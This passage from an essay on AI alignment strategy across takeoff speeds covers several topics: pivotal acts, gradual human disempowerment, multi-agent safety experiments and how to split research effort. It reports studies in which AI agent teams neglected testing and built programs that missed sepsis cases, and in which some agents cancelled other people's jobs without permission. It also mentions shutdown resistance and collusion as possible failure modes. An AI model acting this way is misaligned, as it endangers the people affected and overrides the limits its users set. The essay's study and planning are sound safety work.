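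The weakest part of the argument is how its second and fourth steps fit together. One commenter pointed out that if the first attack wins, it is a pivotal act, so pivotal acts can't be that difficult. If the attacker couldn't stop others from building AGI afterwards, it wouldn't stay dominant for long. Herd replied that an attack might be possible but bloody. Decent people would put it off, so the first to attack would probably be the most ruthless.

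That reply makes the two steps consistent, but the fourth step is still doubtful in a slow takeoff. In the earlier growth model, more computing power makes research go faster. A hidden project with 1% of the world's computing power would therefore fall further behind the others instead of overtaking them. It could win only if a weaker attacker could beat stronger defenders.

Herd cites Eli Tyre's analysis of when this might happen. War would have to favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and the decisive weapon would have to be cheap or easy to develop in secret. Tyre finds these assumptions very reasonable, but they are guesses about weapons that don't exist yet.

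After discussing the essay with its readers, Herd came to expect that the first groups with AGI would attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before the technology spread. Herd hopes they would declare a worldwide moratorium, use as little force as possible to uphold it, and share the benefits. This plan also depends on those groups having a lead, and a slow takeoff may leave them only a few months to act.

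### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without any attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments now serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and so can't neglect human needs for long. AI that does the work better than people removes that dependence and weakens people's ability to steer.

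In the economy, people would lose their wages and their part in business decisions. In culture, AI would produce more and more of what people read and watch. Ideas that harm the people who hold them have tended to die out because they also make a society less productive, but such ideas could survive once the society no longer needed human labour. In government, officials would rely on AI to write and interpret laws, and the state would have less reason to look after citizens whose work it didn't need.

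Each loss can make the others worse. For instance, people with less money have less political influence, and a culture that admires AI's decisions makes it easier to hand more decisions to AI.

This could happen even if every company's AI followed its owner's instructions perfectly. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may be slower than its competitors, and would then have to hand those decisions to AI or lose business. Better alignment could even speed up the process, because owners would trust their AI with more decisions.

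A five-year takeoff gives companies and ministries time to reorganise around AI before superintelligence exists. An alignment plan that considers only each model and its owner would not address the gradual disempowerment that could result. Gradual disempowerment could also happen after a fast takeoff that people survived.

### Would people let it happen?

Tom Davidson, who wrote the 2023 report on takeoff speeds, is not convinced that the process would disempower everyone. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the most plausible versions either involve misaligned AI or leave a small number of people very powerful. People would lose their wages, he argues, but capital owners would still receive income, and governments could tax AI earnings. Human customers would still decide which cultural products sold.

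The few dozen people running the leading countries and AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. If the answer was yes, they would have strong reasons to cooperate to prevent it. Davidson guesses that a world where alignment succeeds but all humans lose power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also thinks people could use far better AI to respond to the problem as it emerged.

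Defenders of the theory reply that income from capital is secure only while the state protects property, and that people without wages couldn't recover if they lost their savings. They also argue that official power can become ceremonial. The British tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but he has little say over it. An AI aligned with a government might similarly serve the institution instead of the person nominally in charge.

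The example of the monarchy is weaker than it looks. British kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which is closer to an ordinary takeover than to a gradual, peaceful loss of power.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that people won't meaningfully resist. These scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that might slow it down, such as organised resistance. How people interpret AI can matter as much as what it does, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Jedlička therefore expects that the mere prospect of superintelligence could cause sudden social upheaval. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed or that the upheaval would be safe.

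Davidson's objections are strongest against the claim that everyone loses power, even presidents and the heads of AI companies. They do little to show that people without much capital would keep theirs, because a slow takeoff in which every AI obeyed its owner could still leave a small elite in control.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegating decisions to AI does not permanently disempower people as long as they keep a realistic way to take those decisions back. For example, a city that lets AI run its water supply could keep trained staff and a second supplier. A slow takeoff would give people time to set up such arrangements, but also time to abandon them as an unnecessary expense.

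### What happens when well-behaved AIs work together?

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested whether good behaviour by one AI carries over to a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model and shared the same goals.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

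Programs built by teams missed many more cases than programs built by single agents. The gap in the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points for two others, and five or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a team safe on one task will be safe on another.

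Diffusion of responsibility explained most of the gap in the sepsis task. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it endangered patients or try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these three differences accounted for about 84% of the gap. They explained a smaller share of the gap in the news task.

Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable fix was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. This combination also worked best when teams wrote consulting proposals. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models might behave differently.

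*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that each serve a different person. Its 77 scenarios cover four simulated settings, where the agents have to share a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for releasing software. For comparison, it also tests a single agent acting for everyone.

The separate agents did worse in all four settings, even when they could message each other. In the computing task, a team running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent. Larger groups also left more of the work undone. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Some other models often cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without permission.

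A different fix worked in each setting. At the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from about 70% to 95%, compared with 84% for a single agent without those instructions. In the computing task, adding a leader to rank jobs by value helped teams of four and eight beat the single agent, but teams of sixteen did not beat it.

Copies of the same model can also fail by all making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services with limited capacity. When the agents in a group had identical information, they left capacity unused. Giving each agent a different number to work from reduced the loss.

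These experiments show that aligning models individually is not enough even for some ordinary office work. They are only weak evidence for gradual disempowerment, since they involved small groups and short tasks, and nobody lost power. The remedies are also harder to apply to society, because a company can appoint a safety lead for its own agents, but nobody has that authority over rival companies and governments.

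### What to add in a slow takeoff

Training and auditing, scalable oversight, and automated alignment research all keep their value in a slow takeoff, but developers need to apply them to groups of AIs as well as to single models. This matters most for automated alignment research, where thousands of agents may divide up a safety case. Every agent could do its part properly and the laboratory could still miss a flaw in the whole argument. The laboratory should put someone in charge of the overall result and test whether the group of agents catches faults that a single agent would catch.

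Alignment methods also have to reach other developers. In the slow takeoff, open-weight models might be less than one generation behind the leader, and nobody can recall them once they are downloaded. A published method that costs little to use would therefore protect more people than a better one that only the leader could afford. Some people would still remove the safeguards or order their AI to do harm, so governments would need defences against AI that faithfully obeys such people.

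To keep people in charge of society, Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's, and studying how to keep whole economies and governments aligned with human interests. The measurements would be especially useful in a slow takeoff, because people could still act on the results.

A slow takeoff breaks plans that rely on a single leader, unless a coalition replaces the leader. Herd thinks a few governments with similar values might together stop AGI from spreading, and that a world with only a handful of superintelligences could survive for a while. At the current lag, open-weight models would reach AGI a few months after the coalition's first member, so the coalition would have to form before then.

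## How should uncertainty about takeoff shape a research portfolio?

Most alignment research should address the most likely kinds of takeoff, but some should address the others, because the first few people to work on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the last few to join a crowded one. The right split depends on how quickly returns diminish, what other people will do later, and which proposals would fail together.

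A portfolio can start from each project's expected value, which is the sum of its value in each takeoff scenario multiplied by that scenario's probability. Suppose a specialised method has a 40% chance of preventing a disaster if takeoff is continuous and no chance otherwise, while a more general method has a 10% chance either way. If a continuous takeoff is 80% likely, the specialised method has a 32% chance of preventing a disaster overall, compared with 10% for the general one. Choosing the specialised method isn't wishful thinking as long as the 80% comes from evidence about takeoff and not from a preference for worlds where the work is easier.

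### Who else will do the work?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, argue that today's technical research should focus on fast takeoffs, which last months, weeks or days, although they would much prefer a slow one. In a slower takeoff, researchers would know what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times as valuable. Public concern might also bring in hundreds of times as much work as before. One more researcher today would add little to the total in a slow takeoff, but much more to the small amount of work possible in a fast one.

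An alignment researcher made a related argument in 2022. In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems appear first in ordinary products, and companies work on them for commercial reasons. People worried about catastrophe should therefore predict what companies will neglect and work on that. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does today, so those people have to do most of the research themselves. The researcher had come to see even debate and amplification partly as forecasts of what companies would do anyway, which is to use one AI to help check another.

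Critics doubted that industry's work would help so much. A company has good reason to fix the faults its customers notice, but its training may only hide the others. Some fixes may also be too specific to reuse. An engineer who adds a thousand patches to a self-driving car may learn little about aligning other systems. Extra people can't always make up for lost time, either. If a research programme takes six years and the takeoff lasts five, the work has to begin before the takeoff does to finish in time.

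The case for concentrating on fast takeoffs also assumes that people do most of the research. If AI systems do it, they could do far more alignment work in even a one-year takeoff than people have ever done. Early human work would then matter most where AI can't replace it, for example in finding out whether the first AI systems to do this research are trustworthy.

### Does effort count most if AI arrives soon?

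Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes a similar comparison for timelines, using scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It separates each scenario's probability from its leverage, which is how much good extra effort would do if that scenario came true.

People usually argue that preparing for 2027 has the most leverage because few others are doing it and the risk of AI takeover would be higher. But a later date gives resources time to grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold over eight years. Researchers would also understand the problem better by then.

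Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is better. Two people at Forethought separately estimated that a future without a takeover would be about 30% and 50% more valuable if full automation came in 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because a 2027 arrival makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. If the two dates were equally likely, work aimed at the 2027 scenario would have to cut takeover risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to be as valuable as work that cuts it by one point in the 2035 scenario.

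Forethought concludes that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines. It thinks funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because spending large sums well takes time and a slower takeoff might let them hire many AI researchers. It tentatively favours even longer timelines for work on improving the future after people have avoided a takeover.

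Forethought admits that it could have ranked the dates differently on another day. Its estimates also don't account for how likely each date is, and several forecasters have moved their predictions towards 2027 since Forethought published the estimates in January. The estimates give funders a good reason to spread out their spending, but they don't give researchers much reason to ignore 2027.

### Dividing a field between two agendas

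The value of joining an agenda also depends on how many people already work on it. Suppose agenda A helps only if takeoff is continuous, which has an 80% chance, and agenda B helps only if it is discontinuous. Let x be the share of researchers who work on A, while the rest work on B.

With square-root returns, an agenda needs four times as many researchers to achieve twice as much. The field's expected value is

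0.8√x + 0.2√(1 − x)

The split is best when moving one more person in either direction gains nothing. This happens when the two agendas have equal marginal value:

0.8 / (2√x) = 0.2 / (2√(1 − x))

Rearranging gives √x / √(1 − x) = 4, so A should have 4² = 16 times as many researchers as B, a split of about 94% to 6%.

With logarithmic returns, every doubling of an agenda's researchers adds the same amount of value. The expected value and the condition for the best split become

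0.8 ln x + 0.2 ln(1 − x)

0.8 / x = 0.2 / (1 − x)

A should now have four times as many researchers as B, so the split is 80% to 20%, the same as the probabilities.

If returns don't diminish at all, everyone should work on A. Logarithmic returns make it infinitely bad to leave any agenda without researchers, however unlikely its scenario, so assuming them makes sense only for agendas that already have some.

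Nobody has measured how much alignment research gains from each added researcher, and the gain probably varies by project. A search through thousands of possible training fixes might keep benefiting from more people, while a theory that needs one central idea might gain little from a twentieth theorist.

### What should the next researcher do?

A newcomer can choose which agenda to join, but not how the whole field is split between agendas. The value of joining an agenda is the probability that it will matter multiplied by what one more person would add to it. The table shows the value of joining B divided by the value of joining A.

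| Current researchers on A and B | B relative to A, square-root returns | B relative to A, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90 and 10 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 95 and 5 | 1.1 | 4.75 |
| 98 and 2 | 1.75 | 12.25 |

If 90 people work on A and 10 on B, which one a newcomer should join depends on which of the two curves is correct. If only two people work on B, the newcomer should join them under either curve, even though B will probably turn out not to matter.

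Future researchers can change the answer even more. Suppose that 90 people work on A today and 10 on B. Suppose also that if takeoff is continuous, newcomers will later do 100 times as much work on A as today's 90 researchers, but nobody new will join B. Joining B now would then be worth about 7.5 times as much as joining A with square-root returns, and over 200 times as much with logarithmic returns. This example illustrates Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument, and it assumes that early work is interchangeable with later work. An early discovery that sent thousands of later researchers in a better direction would be worth much more than calculated here.

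Researchers should also consider their own skills. With 90 people on A, 10 on B and square-root returns, someone who is more than a third better at B than at A should choose B. Many researchers have a larger gap than that between agendas. For example, a theorist who can prove theorems about idealised agents might be poor at engineering training runs. Once the field's split is roughly right, people should mostly choose the agenda they are best at.

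### Three ways to choose

A field that distrusts its probabilities could choose the proposal with the best worst case instead of the one with the highest expected value. It could also minimise regret, the gap between what a proposal achieves and what the best proposal would have achieved in the scenario that happens. The values in this table are made up, and each assumes that the whole field works on one proposal.

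| Proposal | Value if continuous | Value if discontinuous | Expected value | Largest regret | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous specialist | 10 | 0 | **8** | 6 | 0 |
| Jump specialist | 0 | 6 | 1.2 | 10 | 0 |
| Uneven generalist | 7 | 2 | 6 | **4** | 2 |
| Even generalist | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | **3** |

Each rule favours a different proposal. Choosing the proposal with the best worst case ignores probability, so a one-in-a-million scenario could determine the whole programme. Minimising regret also ignores probability, and adding another proposal to the list can change which existing one looks best.

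Choosing by expected value often requires only a rough probability. In this example, the continuous specialist beats the uneven generalist whenever a continuous takeoff is more than 40% likely, so someone who puts the chance at 60% should make the same choice as someone who puts it at 95%. Expected value is therefore the best main rule, and the other two rules help show how much the field would lose if its probabilities were badly wrong. People may still disagree for good reasons. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers who accept identical forecasts can choose differently because their values, constraints and tolerance for risk differ.

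All three rules treat takeoff as something researchers can't influence. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept this for technical work but call it a mistake in choosing a strategy. Suppose a discontinuous takeoff has a 20% chance, and people have a 60% chance of surviving a continuous takeoff and a 20% chance of surviving a discontinuous one. Research that raises the chance of surviving a discontinuous takeoff to 25% raises the overall chance of survival by one percentage point. A policy that cuts the chance of a discontinuous takeoff to 15% raises it by two. Anyone who planned as if a discontinuous takeoff were certain would see no value in the policy.

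The choice of AI design can involve the same trade-off. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect AI modelled on the brain to be harder to understand and control, which makes it look like a bad design if takeoff is fast. But such an AI might also be less able to improve itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely.

### One generalist or several specialists?

A field can divide its people among several proposals. Suppose each proposal's value is proportional to the share of people working on it. If half work on the continuous specialist and half on the jump specialist, the result is worth 5 in a continuous takeoff and 3 in a discontinuous one. This split is never worse than the even generalist and sometimes better, so the even generalist isn't worth funding.

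The uneven generalist does better. To match its value of 7 in a continuous takeoff, the field would have to put 70% of its people on the continuous specialist. The other 30% would achieve 1.8 in a discontinuous takeoff, slightly less than the generalist's 2. A generalist is worth having when no mix of specialists does at least as well in every scenario.

Diminishing returns favour splitting the field between specialists. With square-root returns, putting 49% of the field on the continuous specialist and 51% on the jump specialist gives 7 in a continuous takeoff and about 4.3 in a discontinuous one, clearly better than the uneven generalist. But small teams sometimes achieve nothing. If every agenda needs at least 20 people to get started, a field of 30 can't pursue two, and a generalist may be its best choice.

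### Proposals that fail together

Several agendas provide less protection than they seem to if one event would defeat them all. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* checks seven alignment methods against seven conditions that could make them fail, including deceptive models, collusion between AIs, and extreme or sudden gains in capability. According to the paper, such gains could defeat training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, weak-to-strong training and debate. It rates amplification as safe from this problem, along with representation engineering, which finds and changes a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty. It lists Scientist AI as uncertain.

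These ratings are the authors' own judgements, which they call exploratory. The rating for representation engineering looks too generous, since the patterns it relies on may not carry over to a very different successor. A better-supported conclusion is that the cheapest methods, which all build on today's standard training, share almost all their weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because only one of the seven conditions clearly threatens both, which is that alignment training might generalise in dangerous ways.

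When a portfolio's projects all depend on the same takeoff scenario, a less promising project that works in a different scenario can be the better addition. Suppose a field needs one successful method and has three, each of which can work only in a continuous takeoff and has an independent 50% chance of success in that case. If the chance of a continuous takeoff is 80%, the field has a 70% chance of success. A fourth method of the same kind would raise this to 75%. A method that could work only in a discontinuous takeoff, with a 30% chance of success in that case, would raise it to 76%.

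### Preparing to change course

Google DeepMind prefers safety measures that can be added quickly. These suit an uncertain future, but a field that worked only on them would miss methods that take years to develop. The paper on shared failures recommends keeping some of these slower methods in reserve. For example, if models trained in the usual way began to resist being shut down, developers could switch to a kind of agent designed not to resist.

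A reserve helps only if people can use it in time. Suppose a method needs two years of work, and researchers realise three months into takeoff that they need it. In the slow takeoff they have nearly five years left, so they can start from scratch. In the fast continuous takeoff they have nine months, so they must already have done at least 15 months of the work, unless AI can speed up the rest. In the discontinuous takeoff there may be no time between the warning and the dangerous model, so the method must already be finished.

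The field should start early on work that can't be hurried, even if only a few people do it. It can postpone work that money or AI could expand quickly, though Forethought notes that postponing work for longer timelines can have drawbacks.

Researchers should also decide in advance what evidence would make them switch. Sarma and colleagues suggest two possible triggers: AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. The second may not be far away, since Claude was already leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, though that is a somewhat different measure. They also warn that annual reviews would be too slow if takeoff came in the late 2020s. In the fast continuous takeoff, the takeoff might finish before the next annual review.

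### Planning for 2027 and for later

Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it assumes that superintelligence won't arrive in 2027, or if it assumes that the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback in case they take longer.

This is a good test for a whole field but too strict for a single project. A mathematical theory that won't be ready until 2032 would be useless if superintelligence arrived in 2027, but it could be very valuable otherwise. A team that spends all of 2027 securing one laboratory's computers might leave nothing useful for 2032. The field can pass the test by doing both kinds of work. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the investments they recommend would come too late under the shortest timelines, but still consider them valuable as part of a portfolio.

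Research may not be able to pass the 2027 half of the test at all. Mowshowitz has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it that year, and concludes that people need more time. If he is right, work on slowing AI down belongs in the portfolio too. Funders also need to pass the other half of the test, because a foundation that spent all its money by the end of 2027 would have nothing left if the forecasts were wrong.

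### How the field divides its effort

Estimates of how many people work on each agenda are rough. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on other AI safety work, such as policy. The technical group had been growing by 21% a year. Some readers thought the estimates were too low, and one suggested the true number could be up to twice as high.

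Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives estimates for individual agendas, after spending only about two hours on each.

| Agenda | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (improving models by adjusting their outputs) | Over 500 |
| Reverse-engineering models | 100–200 |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 10–100 |
| Control (getting useful work from AI that may be hostile) | 5–50 |
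| Weak-to-strong training | 2–20 |
| Supervising AIs that improve AIs | 1–10 |
| Scientist AI | 1–10 |
| Mathematical explanations of neural networks, ARC's approach | 1–10 |

The figure for iterative alignment includes teams that do the later stages of training at most AI companies, which is probably why it is nearly as large as the other estimate for the entire technical field.

Published papers are also concentrated in a few areas. Of 2,328 safety papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026, about 28% were on interpretability, 20% on alignment training, 7% on scalable oversight and 1% on agent foundations. Theorists often publish elsewhere, so these numbers may understate the share of theoretical work.

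The 2026 forum post *PSA* goes further, arguing that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence. One commenter replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, and that improvements to today's models will probably help with stronger ones. They agreed that incremental improvements had received much more investment than methods meant to work at any level of capability.

The field may be giving discontinuous takeoffs too little attention or too much, depending on which estimates are right. Suppose iterative alignment and weak-to-strong training count as agenda A, and guaranteed safe AI, Scientist AI and ARC's approach count as agenda B. By Arb Research's estimates, B then has between about 2% and 19% of the researchers. If a discontinuous takeoff has a 20% chance, B's ideal share is 6% with square-root returns and 20% with logarithmic ones. If the chance is 10%, the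 ideal shares are about 1% and 10%.

The case that the field neglects fast continuous takeoffs is stronger, and the evidence of late 2026 makes these more likely than slow ones. In such a takeoff, people would have to rely on AIs to supervise stronger AIs. Arb Research found at most about 30 full-time staff working on weak-to-strong training and the supervision of AIs that improve AIs, compared with more than 500 on iterative alignment. If returns grow with the square root of staff, this split makes sense only if iterative alignment is at least four times as likely to matter. If returns are logarithmic, it must be about 17 times as likely. Both ratios are hard to defend when AI may soon do most AI research. The real gap is probably smaller, because laboratories may do some of this work without publishing it, and Arb Research gives no staff estimate for debate.

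The figures also fit the prediction that companies would pay for alignment work that improves their products. An independent researcher or a charity will therefore usually add more by working on AI supervision or unfinished theory than by helping improve current models. Companies could also expand the field rather than only shifting effort within it. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five leading AI companies.
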